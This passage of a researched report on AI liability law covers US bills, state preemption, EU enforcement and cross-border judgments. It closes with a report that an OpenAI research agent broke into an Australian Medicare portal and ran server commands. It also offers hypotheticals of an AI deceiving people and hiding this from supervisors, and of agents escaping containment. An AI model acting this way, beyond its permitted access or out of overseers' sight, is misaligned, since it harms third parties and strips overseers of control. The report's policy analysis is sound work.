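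These figures do not mean that the law becomes outdated at the same rate. An AI system that can complete longer tasks can be more dangerous without creating a new kind of legal problem. The Commission proposed the directive two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet the directive's rules can cover chatbots because they apply to software in general. The Munich court's reasoning would also apply to a newer model, as long as Google presented the model's claims as an answer to a search.

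Supporters of liability can also reply that open standards, such as negligence, apply to new products from the first day. A court that finds a developer negligent in 2028 can make it pay for harm it did in 2026, so the developer has a reason to take care before any court has considered its kind of product.

Suppose a new AI service does $10 million of harm a year, and legislators take four years to make its developer liable for future harm. If existing law does not cover the service, the developer never pays for the $40 million of harm done in that time. If an open standard might cover it, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that courts will apply it, the developer expects to pay $20 million, which gives it half the incentive that a clear rule would have provided.

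A new statute can sometimes apply to earlier harm as well. The AI LEAD Act would cover every suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Developers who thought the bill likely to pass would have a reason to be careful now. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), however, the US Supreme Court held that courts should assume a new statute does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Under most new statutes, people harmed before enactment must therefore rely on older law.

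The reply that existing law applies from the first day is strongest for familiar harms that happen in a new way. The law already has rules for defamation, hacking and wrongful death, so the main question is whom to hold responsible. The reply is much weaker for harms that current law does not compensate, such as most purely financial losses to strangers. Negligence law also handles truly new dangers poorly, because the first developer to cause such a harm can argue that nobody could have foreseen it or known how to prevent it. If that argument succeeds, the developer escapes liability for the first accident, even though that accident makes the next one foreseeable. This is tolerable when the harm is small, but not when the first accident is a catastrophe.

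### When lawmakers loosen the rules

Legislators can also respond to new technology by reducing firms' duties. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI act that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Deployers would have had to manage the risks and assess each system's impact, and the state's attorney general would have enforced the act.

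Businesses objected to the cost of Colorado's AI Act, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then rewrote it before the original duties took effect. The new version dropped the general duty of care and compulsory impact assessments, and relied more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review.

This may have been a sensible correction if the original duties cost more than they were worth. But Colorado legislators had not yet seen how the duties worked, so the change reflected predictions and political pressure more than experience of harm. A company that prepared early for the 2024 act may also have wasted some of the money it spent, while one that waited saved that money. In an AI race, firms could have used the money and staff to release products faster, so they may be slower to prepare for the next law.

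### The cost of uncertainty

Uncertain law also costs careful firms money. In a survey by Bitkom, a German technology association, 53% of companies named legal hurdles and unclear rules as an obstacle to using AI, according to Computer Weekly. The answers cover the law in general, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from liability. They also come from companies that use AI, which may react differently from the developers racing to build it.

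John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that uncertainty can make a firm take too much care or too little. In the earlier example, a developer faced $30 million of expected harm without safeguards, $10 million with one safeguard and $5 million with two. If the second safeguard costs $7 million, it is not worth buying, because it prevents only $5 million of harm. But if the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will find it negligent for using only one safeguard, it expects to pay $8 million in damages, so it buys the second.

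The same developer could also take too little care. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will require any safeguard. Without a safeguard, it expects to pay $6 million, which is less than the $10 million the first safeguard costs, so it buys nothing, even though the first safeguard would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A clear ruling that the law required the first safeguard but not the second would correct both mistakes.

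The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act argue in the bill's findings that product liability law can encourage safety while giving developers and deployers enough certainty to keep innovating. A federal statute could settle whether AI is a product, but judges would still have to decide case by case which designs are unreasonably dangerous. If Congress tried to avoid that uncertainty by listing required safeguards, it would have to update the list as models changed.

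## Liability compared with rules set in advance and with legal shields

Congress could require precautions in advance, let courts decide liability after harm occurs, combine the two, or protect developers from some lawsuits. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

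### Shavell's four tests applied to AI

Suppose a safeguard that costs $10 million a year would prevent $20 million of expected annual harm at one developer but only $4 million at another, whose agents do less dangerous work. A regulator that cannot tell them apart must require the safeguard of both or neither. If it requires both to buy it, society gains $10 million at the first developer and loses $6 million at the second, a net gain of $4 million. If both are instead strictly liable and always pay for the harm they cause, only the first buys the safeguard, and society gains the full $10 million. But if victims recover in only 40% of cases, the first developer would expect to save only $8 million in damages by buying the safeguard, so neither buys it, and requiring it of both would be better than relying on liability.

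Developers know more than any regulator about their own models, test results and plans, but a regulator can learn things that no single developer knows, such as what went wrong at its rivals. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Neither regulators nor developers know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, which makes it hard to write good rules and hard for a liable firm to judge which precautions are worth taking.

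Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for the harm it might cause. In an earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion refused a $100 million safeguard against a trillion-dollar accident because the safeguard saved it only $25 million in expected damages. A fine can work even if it is far smaller than the harm, because the developer owes it even if no accident follows. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. If the developer's framework promised the safeguard, leaving it out for a year could lead to $365 million in fines. The developer would buy the safeguard even if it saw only a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined.

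The same fine may be too small in a race. Skipping a month-long test would cost about $30 million for a single violation, while a month's lead was worth $100 million in the earlier example. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying that order could cost $10 million a day. People who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

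A regulator can also act when a victim doesn't sue, as was the case with Hugging Face, or never learns which model caused the harm. But the regulator has to notice the violation and have the staff and political support to act on it.

The cost of running each system depends on how many firms the law covers. Regulators must inspect even firms that would never have hurt anyone, while courts deal only with firms accused of causing harm. Inspecting five frontier developers at $20 million each would cost $100 million a year. Inspecting 100,000 businesses that use AI agents at $20,000 each would cost $2 billion, most of it spent on harmless uses.

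The tests therefore favour rules for catastrophic risks at a few developers, and liability for the ordinary mistakes of many deployers. Shavell's companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally best, with a less demanding rule than regulation alone would need. Suppose a third developer's agents control hospital equipment, and a second safeguard costing $15 million would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Even if the regulator doesn't know this and victims recover in only 40% of cases, the developer would buy the safeguard because it saves $20 million in expected damages.

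### Whether liability should lead or fill gaps

According to Weil, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would use tort law mainly to fill gaps. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms or develop fast enough. They also worry that some developers will misjudge the danger and go ahead, and that strict liability could hold back useful innovation.

Weil wants liability at the centre because it makes developers pay for risk without requiring a regulator to know the right precautions. Economists often recommend taxing harms that firms impose on others, and he thinks a tax suits climate change, where emissions are easy to measure but particular damage is hard to trace to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse with AI, where it is hard to measure how much risk a training decision adds but often possible to trace an injury to a particular system.

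Weil also argues that rules spread established safety practices but do little to make firms look for new ones. A strictly liable developer profits from discovering a better safeguard, because it would otherwise pay for the accidents that safeguard prevents. He says his opponents accept that only strict liability has this effect, since negligence law requires only practices already well established.

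In response to doubts that courts can estimate catastrophic risk, Weil argues that regulators have to estimate it too, and with less evidence. In his example, an AI system tricks and pressures people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its supervisors, and the drug injures the participants. A jury setting punitive damages for the catastrophic risk would have seen how the system failed, while a regulator would have had to set its rules before the drug trial began.

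That advantage matters little if the first failure is a catastrophe. A regulator can also require a particular test without estimating the whole risk, as long as it has good reason to think the harm the test prevents outweighs its cost. Weil replies that developers would take such obvious precautions anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. But that assumes they can pay and that victims are likely to win in court, and both assumptions are weakest for catastrophes.

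Weil takes the worries about slow courts and overconfident developers seriously. He would have legislators set strict liability and punitive damages by statute, so that developers knew the rules before any case reached court. He would restrain overconfident developers through compulsory insurance, which he calls "a bit of a hybrid". A developer would have to buy cover or raise enough capital to insure itself before releasing its model, so the insurer would act much like a licensing authority. Both sides want someone to check dangerous models before release, but Weil would give more of that job to insurers.

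They also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest as a possible model. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear reactor safe, but no set of rules would make advanced AI safe, short of banning models above a certain capability. Capping liability would therefore leave the public exposed to a danger that regulation had not removed. Weil's own proposal faces the same problem, because developers cannot adopt safeguards that nobody has invented. They can only delay or cancel a release, and a firm that would go bankrupt anyway has too little reason to do so.

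Weil accepts that liability is not enough in some other areas. It does not cover election disinformation well, because the law seldom compensates that kind of harm. Developers may also be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, however much liability they face, so he thinks security rules and direct government help may be justified.

### How safety rules affect a lawsuit

In most US states, breaking a safety law without a good excuse counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In some states it is only evidence of negligence. The claimant must still prove that the violation caused the harm.

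In the earlier example, a claimant had a 26% chance of proving all four elements of negligence, including a 60% chance of proving breach. If a rule required the missing safeguard and made breach certain, the overall chance would rise to 43%. The developer would then expect to pay $13 million in damages instead of $7.8 million, so it would buy the $10 million safeguard. A paperwork rule would help much less, because late reports seldom cause accidents.

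Audits can provide the evidence that claimants lack. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess them at least every six months. Each report would list weaknesses and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or planned to do. The developer would also publish a redacted version and keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years.

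If an accident followed, victims could ask a court to order the developer to hand over the full report. An ignored recommendation would be strong evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of the recklessness needed for punitive damages. A favourable report would help the developer. The developer and its assessor might therefore prefer cautious wording that gave victims little to quote.

The bill would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small firms would agree to assess a model that could cause a trillion-dollar loss, which they could not pay for anyway. But the immunity would also cover losses of little more than $1 billion, part of which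 an assessor's insurance might have paid. A careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence.

Complying with a safety rule normally helps a defendant but does not decide the case, because US courts usually treat such rules as minimum standards. If compliance were a full defence, developers would have more certainty, but the developer in the hospital example would owe nothing once it met the general rule, so it would have no reason to buy the second safeguard.

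The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, has no such defence for developers. Its main test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm would seem to pass, even if a $100 million safeguard could halve the harm. Under the Hand formula, leaving out that safeguard would be negligent. Preserving negligence claims would therefore let courts hold developers liable for omitting a precaution that the federal test did not require.

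### When a weak rule makes a system less safe

Rules can also reduce safety if they apply to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist can then improve both before selling the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety at either stage.

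A simplified version with only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each firm earns $1 million for every point of safety in the finished product, because customers pay more for safer products. The developer pays (b²/24) million dollars to provide b points, and the specialist pays (d²/16) million dollars to add d more, so each extra point costs more than the one before.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 15 points | Developer must reach 14, specialist 24 |
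|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds | 12 points | 0 points | 14 points |
| Specialist adds | 8 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| Final safety | 20 points | 15 points | 24 points |
| Developer's profit | $14 million | $15 million | $15.8 million |
| Specialist's profit | $16 million | $0.9 million | $17.8 million |

If the regulator sets a minimum of 15 points for the specialist alone, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard. The developer's profit rises by $1 million, but the finished product is less safe than with no rule. If the regulator sets suitable minimums for both firms, the product becomes safer and both earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other.

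Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the safety level firms would have reached without it. This can happen when the rule covers the specialist alone or both firms, but not when it covers only the developer. They prove that some rules will backfire if costs are quadratic, as in this example, firms would otherwise invest in both safety and performance, and improving one does not raise the cost of the other too much. They assume that specialists build on the developer's safety work, although in practice adapting an AI model can damage that work.

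Laufer and colleagues do not include damages in the model, but liability could prevent the backfiring. If the developer in the example also expected to pay $300,000 in damages for each point of safety the product lacked, it would do better to keep investing. Federal proposals that let states regulate the use of AI but not its development could instead leave specialists with weak state rules and developers with no liability, unless federal law put adequate duties on developers.

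### The case for legal shields

Supporters of shields want to keep the United States ahead, give companies one set of rules and protect small firms. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from acting against a national strategy to achieve "global AI dominance". Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, says it would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the country in the lead, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

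The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that replacing state AI laws with federal ones would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The $600 billion figure is not an estimate of what damages claims cost developers.

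CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example in a debate on 1 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would need to do so. He added that small businesses find inconsistent rules especially expensive and may leave some states.

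Conflicting instructions are a good reason for a national standard, but ordinary damages claims seldom create such conflicts. Carmakers sell the same car in states with different liability laws and usually design it to satisfy the strictest. The objection is that the strictest state then sets policy for the whole country, which Congress could address by setting a national liability standard instead of granting immunity.

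Small firms have a better case for some protection, because a lawsuit can cost a small company as much to defend as a large one. A $2 million defence would take 20% of a year's revenue at a firm that earns $10 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $10 billion. But a complete shield would leave a small firm's victims without compensation, so cheaper court procedures for small cases might be a better remedy. Safety rules can exempt small firms more easily. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years.

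### Federal preemption and damages claims

Most US injury claims rely on state law, so a federal law that displaces state law can take away a victim's claim without mentioning lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many injury suits over federally approved devices.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A memo published by the Senate Commerce Committee warned that the proposal's wording would block wrongful death and product liability claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Later attempts to limit state AI laws treated damages claims differently.

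| Text | Effect on state AI laws | Effect on ordinary damages claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | A federal task force challenges them; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband funds | None directly |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to displace laws that impose "undue burdens" | Would keep laws of "general applicability", which should include negligence |
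| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would block laws specifically regulating model development for three years | Would keep general laws; special liability rules for AI development might not survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would block new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Would keep general laws; some claims about warnings could be disputed |
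| Planned rewrite, November 2026 | Would block only laws weaker than the federal one | Probably little or none |

The executive order could not repeal state laws by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state rewrote the act before any court ruled. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no power to override state law.

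The White House also pressured state legislators. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that an AI bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

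The framework and the June draft were both meant to spare "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI notes that experts disagree about what that phrase means. Negligence law applies to everyone, while California's AB 316 and New Jersey's chatbot bill specifically target AI. A broad preemption law might therefore keep older liability rules but remove those that states had written for AI. Just Security says the White House's main targets include state laws that could make developers liable for catastrophic harm.

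The June draft came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who also supports liability for harm by AI agents. Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that the draft would have left states free to regulate what happens after a developer releases a model. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the draft, warning that the industry would use it to challenge other state laws in court.

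The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would block state duties in fewer areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office identifies the act's targets as frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Unlike the June draft, the act sets no end date for preemption. At the December debate, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze, calling it "a lifetime in AI".

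The bill would stop states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new duties on developers in the three areas. It keeps generally applicable laws but does not name tort law or common law, which judges develop through their rulings. Another Senate bill expressly protects "a body of common law", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

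Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test because of poor containment and shut down a factory. A negligence claim over the containment would probably survive, because it has nothing to do with disclosure, audits or incident reports. If the factory owner also claimed a failure to warn, the developer could call this a state disclosure requirement and cite *Riegel*. The owner could reply that the duty to warn is neither new nor specific to AI. The owner has the better argument, but the wording could still lead to an expensive dispute.

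On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, floor preemption. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep laws that protected people more. A state law that added a duty to compensate victims would presumably qualify, although someone would have to decide which laws were "more protective". Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but none of the three speakers at the December debate predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

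### California's SB 813

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have created a safe harbour, which protects firms that meet a stated standard from some or all liability. Private organisations would have certified developers' safety practices. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless it had caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

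The governor signed a much-changed version on 9 September 2026. Sen. McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary system of independent assessments, which starts on 1 January 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the act adds a chapter only to the state's Government Code. California usually puts rules about injury claims in its Civil Code, where AB 316 is, so the signed act probably contains no safe harbour. A developer could still present a good assessment as evidence that it took care.

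### The argument from competition with China

A Chinese company that sells an AI product in the United States generally faces the same liability law as an American company when the product injures someone there, although a US judgment against it may be harder to collect. Chinese developers can also be held liable in China. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay damages over images that infringed the copyright in the character Ultraman.

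The difference is greatest when a Chinese developer sells mainly outside the United States or works for its own government. An American rival that delays a model for safety testing could lose ground to a company that US law hardly affects. But many of the cases described earlier involve precautions that would not delay the next model, such as checking users' ages or correcting a false search summary. The China argument matters most for long tests and postponed releases of frontier models, which are also the precautions that could prevent a catastrophe.

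Under liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes but is not rewarded for benefits to the country. Suppose skipping a test gives an American developer a month's lead, worth $100 million to the developer and another $250 million to national security, but adds $300 million of expected harm. Skipping the test would gain the country $50 million, but a fully liable developer would run it. Liability makes the country worse off in this case if the government has valued the lead correctly.

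A shield would correct that decision but could make others worse. If skipping the test added $900 million of expected harm, the country would be better off waiting, but a shielded developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would still skip it. If the government instead paid a fully liable developer $250 million for the month's lead, the developer would skip the test in the earlier case but run it in this one. Weil likewise prefers subsidizing useful AI work to letting developers impose risks on others.

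Other policies, such as chip export controls, may affect the contest with China more than injury suits do. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A developer with many more chips can train and run larger models regardless of the rules on damages.

Liability also does not make a firm pay for speeding up the race. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese developers learn enough from them to approach the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts people. A court could hold OpenAI liable for the injuries, but Weil thinks it could not plausibly hold Meta liable for adding to the competitive pressure. He therefore suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

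## Enforcing liability against firms in other countries

Any one of four obstacles can prevent a victim from collecting damages from a foreign developer: the court may lack jurisdiction, it may apply the law of a country that doesn't recognize the claim, other countries may refuse to enforce the judgment, or the developer may have no assets or customers that the court can reach.

Suppose the family whose AI heating system caused a burst pipe lives in France, the damage comes to €60,000, and the developer is in California.

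### Which court may hear the case

The family could probably sue at home. EU countries mostly apply their own national rules to defendants from outside the EU, and those rules usually let victims sue where the harm happened.

To hear a case, a US court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A company must answer any claim in the state where it has its headquarters or is incorporated. Courts in other states can hear a claim only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim relates to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his case because the company had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey.

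A foreign developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to people in New Jersey would find it much harder to argue that it did not target the state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company in California over tracking software that it allegedly installed on his phone, knowing he was there. A developer that posts free model weights for anyone to download has a better defence. So does one whose agent attacks a Texas hospital by accident, because the developer did not target Texas.

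In claims under federal law, a court can base its jurisdiction over a foreign company on the company's dealings with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the case. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would solve the problem of delivering a lawsuit but not of collecting a judgment.

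### Whose law applies

A court that hears a case may have to apply another country's law. For most claims that do not arise from a contract, EU courts follow the Rome II regulation of 2007. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. If a developer's AI agent escapes from a test in California and wipes a French company's database, a French court would normally apply French law.

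For defective products, the court applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the developer marketed the product there. If it did not, the court applies the law of the country where the person acquired the product or, failing that, where the damage occurred, with the same marketing condition in each case. But a developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the country concerned can rely on its home country's law.

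The French family would therefore have a claim under French law, including France's version of the Product Liability Directive. A clause in the user agreement choosing California law would not remove that claim, because Rome II lets only businesses agree on the applicable law before the harm happens. French law might not apply if the developer had blocked French users and the family had used software to disguise their location.

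Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy. Each EU country applies its own rules to those claims, so courts could apply several different tests to a false AI summary that damages someone's reputation in several countries.

### Whether another country will enforce the result

If the family wins and the developer has money in Ireland, the family can collect there, because EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically. If all the developer's money is in California, the family needs an American court to recognise the judgment.

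The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to make court judgments easier to enforce in other countries. Its members are the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay and, more recently, Albania, Andorra and Montenegro. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention therefore does not yet cover the two countries with most of the leading AI developers.

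The Hague Judgments Convention also excludes several areas that matter for AI, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property, most competition cases, and administrative matters such as a regulator's fine. It doesn't cover interim orders either, so the Munich injunction over Google's summaries would be excluded both for its subject matter and because it is interim. A court may also refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the victim's actual loss, such as punitive damages.

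Even an ordinary injury claim might not qualify. The convention covers judgments for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The faulty heating update ran in France, but programmers wrote it in California, so the developer could argue that the relevant act took place there. The family's lost photographs are not tangible property. A judgment can also qualify in other ways, for example if the developer defended the case in France without disputing the court's jurisdiction.

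Without a treaty, the family would rely on California's own statute, which lets courts enforce foreign awards of money. The French court must have had a fair basis for hearing the case by American standards, and the developer must have had proper notice. If both conditions are met, a €60,000 award for a burst pipe is fairly easy to enforce in principle, although American legal fees could use up much of it.

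Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, and California's statute on foreign judgments explicitly excludes fines. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said that the test was whether a law punishes an offence against the public or gives a remedy to the person injured. Under that test, a US court could enforce compensation awarded to a family, but not a fine payable to the French treasury. Private lawsuits therefore have an advantage over regulators, because damages are easier than fines to enforce in a company's home country.

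An American who won a judgment against a Chinese developer would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce it. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment because an American court had earlier enforced a Chinese one. However, 2021 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets judges refuse to enforce punitive damages that far exceed the loss. The multiplied damages that Weil and others propose would therefore be least effective against Chinese developers, the competitors that American developers say they fear.

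### Finding someone in Europe to sue

The easiest solution is to avoid foreign enforcement by suing a company in the claimant's own jurisdiction. When the maker is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive also makes other businesses liable, in a set order.

| Business | When it is liable | A model reached only over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | It puts a product from outside the EU on the EU market | Often nobody, if users subscribe directly with the foreign developer |
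| Authorised representative | It holds the maker's written mandate to carry out specified tasks in the EU | Possibly the representative that the AI Act requires |
| Fulfilment provider | There is no importer or representative in the EU, and it provides at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch | Nobody, since there is nothing to pack or send |
| Distributor | The victim cannot identify anyone above in the EU, and the distributor fails for a month to name one or its own supplier | Perhaps a reseller |
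| Online marketplace | The same conditions apply, and it makes the product look like its own or that of a trader it controls | Perhaps an app store, but not the developer's own website |

The chain of liability works well for physical products, because somebody in Europe usually imports or stores a shipment of, for example, heating controllers from Shenzhen. It works less well for online services. If a European family buys a service from a website run from Shenzhen, they may be the only party to the transaction in Europe.

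The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they offer a general-purpose model, although it exempts most open-source models. The directive's definition of a representative seems broad enough to include this one, so a victim could argue that the representative is liable for defects. The representative could reply that its mandate covers paperwork about the model, not the chatbot that caused the damage. No court has ruled on this yet because the directive's rules are only now taking effect.

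The gap matters less for the biggest American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users through Irish companies, which a claimant can sue and whose assets are in the EU. It also matters less when a European firm builds a foreign model into a product it sells under its own name, because the directive then treats that firm as a manufacturer.

Having someone to sue does not guarantee payment. Suppose a Belgian importer with €2 million in assets sells a foreign AI system that causes €20 million of damage. The victims can collect only €2 million plus any insurance. The importer can try to recover what it paid from the developer, but it must then get a judgment enforced abroad, which the victims avoided by suing the importer. Liability affects the developer mainly if importers demand a lower price or an indemnity before they agree to sell its product. A developer that sells directly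 from its own website has no importer to make those demands.

### The EU's power over foreign model developers

Regulators can enforce the AI Act even when there is no victim. The act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

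The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. In the earlier example, a month's lead was worth $100 million, so the maximum fine would outweigh that gain if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of having to pay.

The Commission can also demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can order the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company with no European assets can ignore a fine for a long time, but the Commission can ask app stores, cloud providers and business customers that do have assets in Europe to stop offering its model.

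The Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026, and by the start of December it appeared not to have fined any. In 2025 it published guidelines and endorsed a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

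### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI shows how hard it can be to enforce fines against a company with little to lose in Europe. The New York firm copies photographs of faces from the internet, more than 60 billion by its own count, and sells a tool for searching them, mainly to police. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it nearly €100 million in total for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has paid none of these fines, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*.

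The GDPR applies to some companies outside the EU, and European regulators found that Clearview had breached it and fined the company. But an American court would probably treat the fines as foreign penalties and refuse to enforce them, and Clearview has no office in the EU. It has also not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*.

TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* reports that Clearview did not object to the Dutch fine of $33.7 million and so lost its right to appeal. A company with a Dutch bank account would very likely have objected. The regulator threatened up to $5.6 million more if the violations continued, but a company that ignores the first fine has little reason to worry about a second. The regulator had better prospects against Clearview's customers, and it warned Dutch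 companies that they are not allowed to use Clearview.

Clearview has fought a £7.5 million fine in the United Kingdom, arguing that UK privacy law did not apply because it sells only to foreign law enforcement. A tribunal rejected that argument in October 2025 and sent the case back to a lower tribunal. A year later, the company was still contesting the fine and arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

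In Illinois, by contrast, private claimants using state and other privacy laws obtained a settlement from Clearview that their lawyers valued at more than $50 million. Clearview could not ignore that claim because its business and assets are in the United States. But the claimants received a 23% stake in the company's value instead of cash, so what they collect depends on how well Clearview does.

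Even companies that European authorities can reach often pay fines slowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology firms with European headquarters in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Because these firms have offices and revenue in Ireland, they will probably have to pay if they lose their appeals. But at the 10% discount rate used earlier, paying a €500 million fine after five years is equivalent to paying only about €310 million today, unless the authorities add interest.

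Noyb has also filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case, Clearview's executives could face prison. That would not bring in the unpaid fines, but it could make travel to Europe risky for the executives.

### The agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in parliament.

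The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

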